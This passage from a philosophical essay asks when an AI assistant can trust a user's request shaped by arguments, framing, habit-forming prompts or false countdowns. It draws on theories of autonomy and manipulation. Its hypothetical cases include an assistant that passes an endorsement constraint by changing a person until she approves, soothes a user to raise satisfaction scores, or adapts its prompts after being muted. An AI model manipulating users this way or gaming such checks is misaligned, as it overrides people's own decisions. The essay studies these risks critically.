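The problem is that the test uses θ_T. The system's actions help to determine θ at every step, including the final state, which is then used to judge those actions. The system can therefore reduce D either by bringing about events that the person has good reason to approve of or by changing her until she approves of whatever happened, and the constraint doesn't distinguish between the two.

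Some invented numbers show how this could favour the worst policy. Suppose D runs from 0 to 10, ε is 3, and Maya's assistant has a year. If it helps honestly with her language course, she makes slow progress and wishes it had pushed her harder, so D is 4. If it steers her towards meal orders instead, she still cares about the course and resents the lost year, so D is 7. If it steers her towards meal orders and also talks down the course until she stops caring about languages, D is 0. Only the last policy passes, although Maya might have scored it at 9 at the start of the year. An assistant could therefore pass by changing a person so thoroughly that she no longer objects to the change.

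Besides this constraint, Kanwal and Tran limit how far and how fast a system may shift preferences compared with a baseline policy, and they require that factual errors behind a person's preferences not increase in expectation. These limits would rule out some of the worst cases, but an assistant could still soothe Alice slowly enough to stay within them, without telling her anything false. The soothing might even help satisfy another of their constraints, on conflict between the layers of preference, since Alice's appetite and her values stop conflicting once she no longer values her health. The protection against manipulation therefore comes mainly from the limits on influence, and the endorsement constraint adds little.

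### Judging before, during or after

The timing of the endorsement matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran chose a fixed endpoint for simplicity, and they mention that designers could require endorsement over a window of time instead.

A judgement made before the influence begins can't be affected by it. Alice would have rejected the soothing if asked at the start. But the earlier self also has a history, and may know too little to judge well. The lawyer might have dismissed painting before her colleague spoke, and a child who has never enjoyed a book is badly placed to judge literature lessons. If the earlier judgement always takes priority, people can't learn to want anything they don't already see the point of.

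If the person judges while the influence is under way, she can object before it has taken full effect. That suits slow influences such as Maya's evening prompts, provided that she knows about them and someone asks her more than once. Judging during the influence works badly when it is short and intense. Watson noticed that a desire can colour a person's evaluations while it lasts, so that she considers its object worthwhile then but not before or after. Someone with four minutes left on a countdown may be in that state.

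A person who judges a want afterwards can draw on experience, and if the influence was passing, they can also think clearly again. By the next morning, the countdown no longer pressures Maya, and she can say whether she still wants the subscription. If the influence is lasting, the later judgment is the least trustworthy of the three, because the influence still affects the person judging.

Requiring the person's approval at every moment would avoid having to choose which moment counts, but it has a serious drawback. Kanwal and Tran discuss a related proposal by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might come to have, and they expect it would often recommend doing nothing. A better rule is to look for a moment when the particular influence is weak. If the influence is pressure that fades, the system should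 wait. If it changes what the person values, the system should give weight to what she said before it began, and tell her about the change before asking her again.

### What Maya would stand behind

This view is easiest to apply when an argument shaped the want. If Maya accepts an argument based on her own wish for free evenings, she endorses the want, and the assistant should place the order.

The case where a true fact about her spending shaped the request is nearly as easy, because she presumably approves of wanting to waste less money. But if one birthday dinner inflated the £65, checking whether she endorses that want won't reveal the problem, because the want is sound and the mistake is in her belief about how to satisfy it. The assistant has to correct that belief for a separate reason, such as the duty to disclose that applied to Miguel's doctor.

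When framing has shaped the request, the question is whether Maya still thinks the subscription is worth having after seeing the monthly and yearly prices alongside the daily one. If she does, it doesn't matter which price first tempted her. If it appeals to her only as £1.33 a day, the assistant has no endorsed want to act on.

Habit is the hardest case for this view, though it caused no difficulty when a clear request was enough. Maya may be like the wanton, ordering most nights without any view about whether she wants to be someone who does. Or she may be like the naturally kind person, whose habits suit her so well that she has never needed to think about them. The assistant can ask whether she wants to keep eating this way, and it should stop the order if she says no. A yes is enough on Frankfurt's account, but after three months of prompts it is weaker evidence than the same answer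 on the first evening, especially if the assistant sent the prompts.

In the false countdown case, the assistant should again tell her the truth before asking whether she still wants the order. She will probably stand by it if she had already settled on this service, but if she wanted it only because time was running out, she will stop wanting it once she knows there is no deadline. In either case, a hurried "yes" carries little weight under Dworkin's condition, because the countdown worked by leaving her no time to reflect.

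## The view that the want must have formed in the right way

If a skilled shaper can produce a person's approval along with the want, nobody can tell from her present attitudes alone whether the want is hers. Many philosophers conclude that how the want formed also matters, and that a shaped request has authority only if the want behind it arose by an acceptable process.

Philosophers agree that some ways of forming a want are unacceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, brainwashing and addiction are the favourite examples of threats to autonomy, but philosophers have reached no consensus on what makes them threats. Without an answer, an assistant can't use the view to decide what to do about a request shaped by a phone prompt or a price.

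### Twins with different pasts

The usual argument for looking at the past relies on "psychological twins", an example that *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) uses to introduce the debate. Two women have exactly similar beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed this character in the ordinary way, while a team of brainwashers implanted it in the other against her will. Suppose that each now asks an assistant to give half her savings to the same religious movement. Both requests are clear, and both women endorse the want behind them. Most people still feel that only the first woman's want is her own. Since the two women are alike now, the difference must lie in their pasts.

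Frankfurt, who was prepared to accept manufactured approval, denies that the twins differ in responsibility, as long as the implanted desires fit with the rest of the second twin's psychology. David Shoemaker looks for a difference between the twins as they are now, and suggests that the brainwashed one can't examine her implanted values critically. Weimer answers that brainwashers could leave their victim able to reflect, but make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them and seldom thinks to question them.

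*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) defends Frankfurt's side using an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In the example, manipulators secretly turn a woman named Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if Beth then maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because the injury expresses real ill will, wherever it came from.

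He may be right about blame, but as with the willing addict, that doesn't settle what others may do at her request. If the new Beth told an assistant to sell her house and send the money to her manipulators, the fact that she could be blamed for a crime would be a poor reason to do it.

### Christman's test of resistance

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman counts a person as autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

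1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality is a weak requirement that rules out circular preferences and manifest inconsistencies among a person's beliefs. Christman considered requiring objectively good reasons for the desire but decided against it, because such a test could overrule everything the person herself thinks and so would no longer measure self-government.

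These conditions handle the case of a hypnotist who implants a desire along with lasting approval of it, since hypnosis inhibits reflection. They also count against the assistant that soothed Alice out of her worries about her health. She paid no attention to what the soothing was doing to her, and at the start she would have resisted it if she had. Her later contentment doesn't change that. But the first condition doesn't say when she has to imagine attending to the process. After six months of soothing, she might have noticed it and not minded.

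Christman later replaced this test. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes the newer version, from 2009, which concerns the basic values and commitments around which a person organises her life. She must be able to act on them and to reflect on them critically. It must also be true that she would not feel alienated from a commitment if she reflected on it at length, in varied conditions and knowing how it arose. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the commitment has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The reflection must also be free of anything that distorts it.

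The change makes the test less demanding, because people can live with traits they don't fully approve of. Quante doubts that it is an improvement. If only deep alienation counts, nearly everyone passes, and if milder kinds count too, the test is as demanding as the requirement of wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to avoid. He recommends treating people as autonomous by default and looking closer when there is a specific challenge.

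The test is hypothetical, which causes a further difficulty. The reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that someone who had never asked how to live could pass it, and that other people could judge her autonomy without hearing from her. The second objection is serious for an AI system because it would be predicting how its principal would feel about her own past. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that tests of reflection seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

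Weimer suspects that the new test can't distinguish the twins either, since a person's present psychology determines how she would react to learning about her past. The brainwashed twin would have a more disturbing past to learn about, but thorough brainwashers would have made her indifferent to that too.

### When a person is stuck with a want

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, argued that a desire's having formed in the right way isn't enough to make it autonomous. He imagines an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to make herself a heroin addict so she can study the experience first-hand. She succeeds, then realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges it best to get rid of the desire at once. She can't, even though the desire's history fully meets Christman's 1991 standards, since she cultivated it deliberately.

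According to Mele's own theory, in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, a want fails to be a person's own if two things are true. It formed in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result she is now practically unable to shed it. Mele explains elsewhere that an unsheddable value is, very roughly, one that she can neither eradicate nor significantly weaken. He makes an exception if she arranged the bypassing herself, and another if she has, or used to have, values that would support her identifying with the want, provided those values aren't themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she didn't arrange.

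Because both parts must hold, forming in the wrong way doesn't permanently disqualify a want. This is an advantage for a theory of requests, because if only a want's history mattered, an assistant that discovered a bad history could do nothing about it. On Mele's theory, the assistant can ask whether the person is still able to drop the want, and perhaps help her do so.

But Weimer points out an odd gap in the theory. It does not count the addiction specialist's desire against her, because nothing bypassed her when she acquired it. Requiring that people always be able to shed their values would be too strict. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could not abandon his protest against the Church, and few would conclude that his convictions weren't his. Weimer therefore asks whether a person can respond to important news. If Luther had received reliable evidence that a rebellious translator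 had inserted the passages he relied on, and had been unable to take it in or act on it, his convictions would have controlled him. The addiction specialist can recognise the danger but can't act on that knowledge. Another addict might have the willpower to quit but be unable to think about anything except the next dose, and Weimer holds that she is just as unable to respond.

Mele also argues that responsibility requires only the absence of a bad history. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he discusses Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values, each of which she can shed. If such a being is possible, Mele thinks she could be responsible for the first thing she does, even though she has no past in which to have formed her values properly. The same rule suits an AI assistant for more practical reasons, since few people could document how they came to like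 Thai food, and they shouldn't have to before ordering it.

### Sour grapes and hidden explanations

A want can also form in the wrong way without a manipulator. In a fable that the social theorist Jon Elster made famous among philosophers, a fox can't reach some grapes, tells himself that they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person unconsciously alters to fit the available options. He thought this undermined autonomy, but that people could sensibly adjust their wants to their circumstances if they did it deliberately, as when a runner with a bad knee sets out to develop a love of swimming. He called this character planning.

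Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster failed to explain what separates the fox from the runner. The difference can't be that the fox's change was unconscious, because hunger and sleepiness also arise unconsciously and don't threaten anyone's autonomy. Colburn proposes that the problem is covert influence. An influence is covert if it would stop explaining a person's want once she knew about it. The fox can't think "I believe the grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing it for that reason. The runner knows why she took up swimming and still wants to swim.

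Colburn applies the test to an invented cosmetics brand, borrowed from Crisp, whose advertising secretly links the product to the customer's desire for adventure. An open claim that people with a sense of adventure should buy this face cream would only be funny. He allows that a person may keep an induced want after learning its source if she finds other reasons for it, but those reasons then explain why she has it.

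Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. A fox who no longer minds about the grapes may be better off. Colburn's case depends on his conception of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable, and somebody who cares mainly about contentment has little reason to accept that conception. Colburn's position is stronger for requests, though. A request is supposed to express the person's own decision, and if the reasons she would give for it do not help explain why she made it, it expresses her decision much less than it seems to.

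### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI systems in a sequence of essays called *The Value Change Problem*. The opening essay, *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), argues that human values are malleable. The sequence goes on to argue that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect both. Legitimacy depends on how the change comes about. Whether the new values are good is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because the change also alters the standards the person would use to judge them.

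Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he appreciates the music as deeply as the friend who took him. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion, including psychoactive drugs, to make its members love it. Finley has no particular feelings about jazz until a video platform's recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees, shows Finley many videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, reading books on jazz and going to concerts.

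Ammann offers two criteria for telling such cases apart. The change should be self-determined, meaning that the person takes an active part in bringing it about, and she should be able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel began his change deliberately and could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then exploited her psychology until she could no longer change course.

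Unlike Daniel, Finley wasn't pursuing an inkling, and the company's commercial interests probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back. But nothing overpowered Finley as the cult overpowered Elsa. Ammann leaves the case open, concluding that it has features of both Daniel's and Elsa's, and presents her account as a starting point. Her conclusion is fair but inconvenient for designers, because most of an AI assistant's influence on its users will be more like that of Finley's videos than that of a cult.

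*The Value Change Problem* also argues that AI systems should avoid blocking legitimate value changes as well as causing illegitimate ones, since a society that arbitrarily kept people from exploring new pursuits would take away part of their freedom. An assistant could block such changes with no ill intent. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant optimises for the values he already has, or for making him more predictable, he is less likely to come across anything that would change him.

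*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) supports the warning with a formal model, in which anchoring AI systems more strongly to people's past preferences consistently lowered the population's utility. Letting the systems update quickly on new preferences could offset some of the loss. But a system that quickly adopted Daniel's love of jazz would adopt Elsa's just as quickly, so it would still need a way to tell the two apart.

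### Upbringing, prejudice and commitments

Parents and teachers shape children's wants long before the children can judge the process. Kanwal and Tran trace the practice back to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train desire through habit, and they note that institutions still treat fairness and tolerance as things to cultivate. Christman's 1991 conditions, taken strictly, would disqualify many wants formed this way. Suppose a girl complained through every violin lesson, but at thirty she loves the instrument and asks her AI assistant to order new strings. Her request plainly carries authority, even though she resisted the process that led to it.

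Mele's theory gives the better answer. Her parents may have bypassed what little control she had at six, but she could give up the violin now, so they didn't leave her stuck with it. The same standard counts against an upbringing that leaves an adult unable to question it.

People may also resist influences that are good for them. Suppose a man who dislikes immigrants rents an allotment beside a family from abroad. Over two summers they lend him tools and swap seedlings with him, and he grows fond of them without noticing. He asks his AI assistant to send £50 for their daughter's wedding. If he had foreseen his fondness, he would have moved to another plot, so his want fails Christman's first condition. Requiring minimal rationality doesn't change this result, because a prejudice needn't contain a manifest contradiction, and Christman rules out appealing to objectively good reasons.

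It would be absurd for the assistant to hesitate. Christman's later test avoids this result, because the man can look back on the change without feeling alienated from it. But Alice may look back on the soothing without feeling alienated either, so the later test would excuse her assistant too.

Colburn's test separates the two cases better. The man can learn that he changed because he got to know his neighbours, and that is still a good reason for the gift. Alice became calm because she took the assistant's reassurance to be about her health. If she had known that the assistant reassured her because doing so raised her satisfaction, she would hardly have found it reassuring.

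Commitments that remove the ability to turn back are a problem for Ammann's second criterion. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his cravings can't correct the treatment halfway through a trance, but his new indifference to cigarettes seems as much his own as anything he wants. Mele makes an exception for bypassing that the person has arranged, which covers the smoker. Colburn likewise allows that someone who has failed to reshape his own character might knowingly hand the job to an expert in covert methods. Christman went further and argued that, for any process said to subvert autonomy, someone could autonomously want her choices formed that way.

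So people can give up the ability to turn back, provided they do it knowingly. But that permission has limits. The addiction specialist chose her addiction, but once she has understood the danger and wants to stop, her original choice no longer gives an assistant good reason to order more heroin. Likewise, Alice may instruct her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, but if she later learns that the diet was pointless and asks for that food, the assistant should listen.

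### How Maya came to want it

The true fact about Maya's takeaway bill is not a problem if it is also fair, because she can know how it changed her mind and still want the subscription. But if one birthday dinner accounts for most of the £65, the figure persuaded her only because she didn't know that. On this view, the omission is a defect in how her want formed, so the assistant should mention the dinner before ordering.

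Of the five wants, the one formed by argument has the best history. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) calls philosophical dialogue the one general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy, and contrasts it with rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose. The argument for Maya's subscription may well have been made for such a purpose, but she could examine every step, so the assistant should order it.

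The test for framing is whether £1.33 a day would still appeal to her if she knew that someone had picked the daily figure to make £40 a month feel small. If it would, the framing did no harm. If she isn't sure, the assistant can tell her why the daily figure was used and ask again.

The theories differ on the evening prompts. The prompts aren't covert in Colburn's sense, since Maya can know that three months of them gave her the habit and still order out of habit. Christman's original test depends on whether she would have resisted on the first evening if she had seen where the prompts were leading. If she switched them on because she wanted to eat regularly, her case is close to Daniel's. If the assistant's provider switched them on to raise its revenue, she is in Finley's position, because she could have turned them off but never chose the direction. The view gives no firm verdict in that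 case. The assistant should at least tell her who started the prompts and why, and make it easy to stop both the prompts and the subscription.

The false countdown fails every version of the test, because it works by rushing Maya into deciding without reflection and depends on her not knowing that it is false. But a want's history can also count in a request's favour. If Maya had settled on this service before she saw the countdown, the assistant should still tell her she needn't hurry, but it has no reason to doubt that she wants the meals.

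## The view that manipulation cancels a request's authority

The last two views are about a defect in Maya's want, either in whether she approves of it or in how it formed. Another common view is about what someone did to her. It holds that a request has no authority if someone manipulated her into making it, much as a fraudster can't hold his victim to a contract.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold a version of this view, that manipulating a patient undermines her consent, but they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. An assistant that followed the view would need a definition of manipulation on which it always cancels a request's authority. Philosophers dispute both how to define manipulation and whether it always has that effect.

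### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting her vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open, since a person who hears an argument or a threat usually knows that someone is trying to influence her.

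People can hide an influence without lying. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist who advertises only to people he suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst. Everything in the advertisement may be true, and the reader can see that it is an advertisement, but she doesn't know why it appeared just then. AI researchers have taken up this definition of manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulation to its users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

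The main difficulty is manipulation that everyone can see, such as a teenager nagging his parents for a new phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence can allow for it when she decides. But the teenager isn't trying to hide the nagging or its aim. And as Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics*, such tactics can work on people who are well aware of them. A parent may know exactly what the teenager is doing and still buy the phone to get some peace.

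### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle had proposed a different account, which treats manipulation as similar to lying but broader. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, while a manipulator may also try to give her an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or fix her attention on something that hardly matters to her choice. Iago does all of this to Othello when he plants evidence of an affair and then encourages the jealousy it causes. Claudia Mills similarly describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty belief, emotion or focus is typically not in the person's interest.

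These philosophers disagree about which standard determines what counts as faulty. Noggle and Mills use the manipulator's own standards, so a zealot who frightens people about a danger he sincerely believes in isn't manipulating them. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the zealot might be manipulating them.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a counterexample. Taylor can't afford the rents in his city, so he moves into a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels he must join in to keep his room. His housemates seem to be manipulating him, yet they needn't have tricked him, since he may be right that he would lose his room if he refused.

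Accounts of manipulation as pressure fit Taylor better. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it but agrees for the sake of their relationship. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so the doctor's conduct falls between persuasion and coercion. Iago is the obvious counterexample to the view that all manipulation is pressure, because he can ruin Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

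In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas, defining manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving her or playing on a supposed weakness of hers. In his best-known example, a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make a scene. The police talk him down and bring him back half an hour later, and the clinic admits him.

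Smith deceived the police but not the officer, who knew what he was doing. Rudinow thinks he manipulated her as well. It is hard to say what weakness of hers he exploited, since giving in was reasonable once the police had arrived. He changed her options without changing her mind. An assistant could do something similar to Maya by leaving cheaper meal services off the list it shows her. She might reason well about the list and still choose the service the assistant was steering her toward.

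Joining the accounts with an "or" also doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by causing mistakes, trickery by producing a faulty state of mind and pressure by getting people to act against their better judgement. But given the rents, drinking with his housemates may be Taylor's best option, in which case he makes no mistake. Shlomo Cohen has given up on a strict definition and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a vulnerability or lacking transparency, with no single feature required in every case.

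### Interfering with a person's reasons

Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. She can fall short by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) borrows an example from Eric Cave that fits this definition well. A man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend. Halfway there, he sets off her compulsion to check the stove, and she turns back, so they miss the play, as he intended. She had thought it over and decided to go, and the compulsion overrode that decision.

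Gorin's own examples count against the definition. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. But his advice was good, and you were right to follow it, so you don't seem to have fallen short in any way.

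Gorin explains that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, and that good reasons often work best. He later described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This definition covers the two months of good advice because it concerns how the manipulator chooses what to say, whereas Renzo's concerns what happens to the listener's reasoning.

### The surgeon who says "90% survival"

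Framing is a useful test of these definitions because it need not involve any false statement. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* defines a framing effect as a systematic difference in people's choices when someone describes logically equivalent options as gains instead of losses. Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation, and his surgeon can tell him either that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival figure. The surgeon thinks the operation is best, so she gives him that figure. He agrees, but he would have refused if she had given him the death rate.

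If manipulation is hidden influence, the surgeon manipulated the patient, because he heard the number without noticing how the wording affected him. She also manipulated him by Renzo's definition, because the wording decided his choice even though it is no reason for or against an operation. She put no pressure on him. Whether she tricked him is harder to judge. His belief is true, and by the surgeon's standards his attention is where it should be. But if he takes "90% survive" to mean "at least 90%", she has caused him to have a false belief about the risk.

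Gorin describes a doctor who uses the opposite frame. His patient is ninety and wants every treatment that might extend her life. The doctor thinks one expensive treatment would be futile and has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, and she "refuses". Everything she values favours accepting the treatment, so the frame leads her to choose against her own aims. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that fits her considered judgement but that her illness makes difficult. Gorin thinks this doctor also manipulates her patient, but does nothing wrong.

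Cases like these are part of a wider dispute about "nudges", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's word for deliberate changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards better decisions without forcing them. Some defenders of nudges argue that the surgeon can't avoid framing, because she has to state the risk somehow, and if she gives both figures, one must come first. Similarly, a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level and may as well choose the salad. Since some influence is inevitable, these defenders conclude, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulation.

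The problem with this argument is that it may be wrong to exert an influence on purpose even if nobody can avoid exerting it by accident. The job applicant who pushed his rival off the crowded train is an example.

The comparison is less helpful about what the surgeon should do instead. The applicant could have avoided elbowing anyone, but the surgeon must say something, and if she knows the research, she can hardly choose her words without knowing their likely effect. She can still avoid choosing them for that effect. She can give both figures, and if the patient's answer seems to depend on the wording, she can ask again with the opposite wording and discuss with him why his answer changed. An assistant can do the same with Maya's daily and monthly prices.

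Susser and colleagues judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct one. They don't count nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels encourage people to stop and think. Placing salad at eye level is plausibly manipulative, since it uses a bias that diners don't notice. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

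### Manipulation without intentions

Most of these definitions require the manipulator to intend something, which is a problem when the influence comes from software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps those that increase some target, such as sales. It might settle on the same payday countdown that a cynical salesman would have picked, although no person chose it. If manipulation requires human-like intentions, then nobody manipulated the customers, even though the countdown affected them in the same way.

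Manipulation may not require conscious intention, even between people. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, but as Manne tells the story, it is natural to call the presents manipulative.

Klenk responds by defining manipulation by a lack of care, where the manipulator chooses a method because it works and not because it might reveal reasons to the person. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022), he compares this to Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who means to say something false, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. The definition covers Iago, the cafeteria manager and the man with the two-month plan. It can also cover software if indifference depends on how a system selects its messages. If developers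 reward an assistant only for the orders its messages produce, it will send Maya whatever message gets her to order, whether or not that message gives her a reason to.

But this definition may be too broad. A job applicant might wear a good suit to an interview because it impresses people, though it reveals little about how she would do the job, and few people would call that manipulation. If developers trained an assistant purely on users' ratings, the definition might also count almost everything it told users as manipulation, including the helpful parts.

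Klenk (2022) also approaches the problem from the victim's side. He argues that even if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's beliefs would be flawed in the same way. On this account, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". This approach suits questions about requests because a request's authority depends more on what happened to the person making it than on what went on inside whatever influenced her. But the definition relies heavily on "in the relevant sense". Without that qualifier, it would wrongly count a woman who orders a stronger lock after a burglary as manipulated, because an injustice explains her order.

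Before the paper about Alice, its first author helped write a survey of these problems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Maya's evening prompts show how each would work.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would improve its score in training. If the provider trained the assistant to increase orders, the assistant had an incentive to build Maya's habit. As Carroll and colleagues use the word, a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective, which doesn't require a human-like mind. One sign of intent is that the system adapts to keep its influence. If Maya muted the seven o'clock prompt and the assistant started mentioning dinner in its replies at half past six, its influence would look much less accidental.

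Covertness is the degree to which she is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. She sees each prompt, but may not know that the series is meant to form a habit. Judging harm requires comparing her situation with what it would have been without the prompts. Her earlier tastes are a poor guide to that, since people change anyway. Any other comparison involves guesswork and a judgement about which changes are good.

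Carroll and colleagues don't combine the criteria into a definition, because each causes problems. A system may have an incentive it never acts on. If intent weren't required, a single random action could count as manipulation. If all intentional influence counted, harmful or not, software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn would count too. They think covertness is probably necessary, because someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The nagged parent is an awkward case for them, because he knows what his son is doing and doesn't welcome it, but could still say no.

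Of the four, covertness matters most to a request's authority. An incentive or signs of planning are evidence that something may have gone wrong, and they are useful to developers. Harm matters less than one might expect, because an influence can take a decision away from Maya even if the meals turn out to be good for her.

### Which of Maya's orders would be void

Suppose for now that manipulation always cancels a request, that someone deliberately chose each influence to get Maya to subscribe, and that the £65 figure for her takeaways is fair. Whether it matters who chose the influences is a separate dispute. On these assumptions, the accounts would give the following answers about whether her order is void.

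| Account of manipulation | True fact | Argument | £1.33 a day | Evening prompts | False countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | If their purpose is hidden | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No | If it is meant to distract her from the real cost | Probably not | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No | If they amount to nagging | Yes |
| Interference with reasons | No | No | If the wording decides it | If she stops weighing the choice | Yes |
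| Deception or a weakness | No | No | If it plays on a known bias | If they come when she is tired | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The order that followed the countdown would be void on every account, but for different reasons. The trickery account relies on the seller's lie about the deadline, the pressure account on the ten-minute limit, and the hidden-influence account partly on the payday timing. If the deadline were real, Maya would have no false belief about it, but the seller would still be hurrying her, and he would still have secretly chosen payday because she spends freely then.

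The accounts differ most on the prompts, which are visible and needn't mislead her about anything, but may wear her down over three months as a nagging child would. If the assistant had made its £65 figure unfair by deliberately leaving out the birthday dinner, that order would also be void under every account except the one based on pressure.

The most surprising answers are in the last row. If the seller used the argument about Maya's free evenings only because it sells subscriptions, he was indifferent to her reasons, and her order would be void even though she checked every step and agreed. This suggests that the assumption that manipulation always cancels a request may be wrong.

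### From manipulation to lost authority

Some manipulation is too minor to matter. Suppose the seller tells every customer on its website that she has excellent taste. The compliment is minor trickery, since it is insincere and meant to make Maya feel more pleased with herself than her purchase warrants, but it would be absurd to hold up her order because of it.

Philosophers have had a similar debate about lies told to get someone to agree to sex. Tom Dougherty argues that such a lie invalidates consent whenever it concerns the encounter and conceals a deal breaker for the person deceived, however trivial it may seem to others. Bromwich and Millum reject his argument in *Lies, Control, and Consent*. Whoever is right about sex, it makes sense to look for deal breakers in a purchase. If Maya ordered only because the seller falsely told her that the packaging was compostable, the lie deprived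 her of something she cared about. The compliment probably made no difference. Even if it tipped a close decision, a sunny morning could have done the same without giving anyone a reason to cancel her order.

A person can also be manipulated into doing what she had already decided to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. If she then asked her AI assistant to book a hotel room, it should clearly book one.

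Susser and colleagues would reply that Irving has still harmed her, because manipulation damages people's decision-making even when it leads them to their own goals. They compare it to waking up without a lifelong bad habit, when you would be glad but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. That may be a fair complaint against Irving, but it is not a reason to deny Tonya the room.

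Defenders of the view usually appeal to autonomy to explain why manipulation cancels a request's authority. But in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. Sarah Buss points out that manipulators typically rely on their targets to make a choice of their own. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no feature that makes actions wrong, including disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. If that is right, showing that Maya's request is defective requires saying what the manipulation did to the request, not just that someone manipulated her.

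An argument can also mislead when everything in it is true. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. Suppose the argument for Maya's subscription is sound, but the assistant knows that each meal takes fifty minutes to cook and doesn't mention it. She can check every step without noticing the omission, and the subscription won't give her the free evenings she wants. The assistant should tell her about the cooking time before it orders.

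It should do so even if nobody manipulated her. If a friend had made the same argument but forgotten about the cooking, her request would rest on the same mistake. Conversely, if the man with the two-month plan advised you to move your savings to an account with better interest, he was manipulating you, but your request to move them would still be sound.

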